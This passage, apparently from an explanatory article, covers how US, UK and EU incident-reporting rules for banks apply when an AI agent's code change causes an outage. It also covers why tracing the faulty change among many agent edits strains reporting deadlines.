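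American banks have 36 hours to notify their regulator of the most serious computer incidents. The regulators' examples include a failed system upgrade or change that causes widespread outages, so the rule covers more than cyberattacks. In the UK, firms must tell the FCA about anything it would reasonably expect to be told. Smaller failures may fall below these thresholds. If the payments screen hid a few hundred payments for an hour, the bank would probably record the fault and compensate anyone who lost money, without filing a major incident report.

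These duties apply whether a person or an agent wrote the change, but an agent can make the deadlines harder to meet. An engineer whose change broke the transfers program can tell colleagues what it was meant to do. If an agent made 40 changes that afternoon, the bank has to work out from its records which one caused the failure, while customers are still complaining and the four-hour deadline is approaching.

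The final report under the Resilience Act must include the root cause. A bank that discovered that an agent's change had caused a major outage would have to explain this to its supervisor, who could then ask who had allowed the agent to make the change. For Amazon's shop, by contrast, the public evidence consists of leaked notes, a deleted passage and a company denial.
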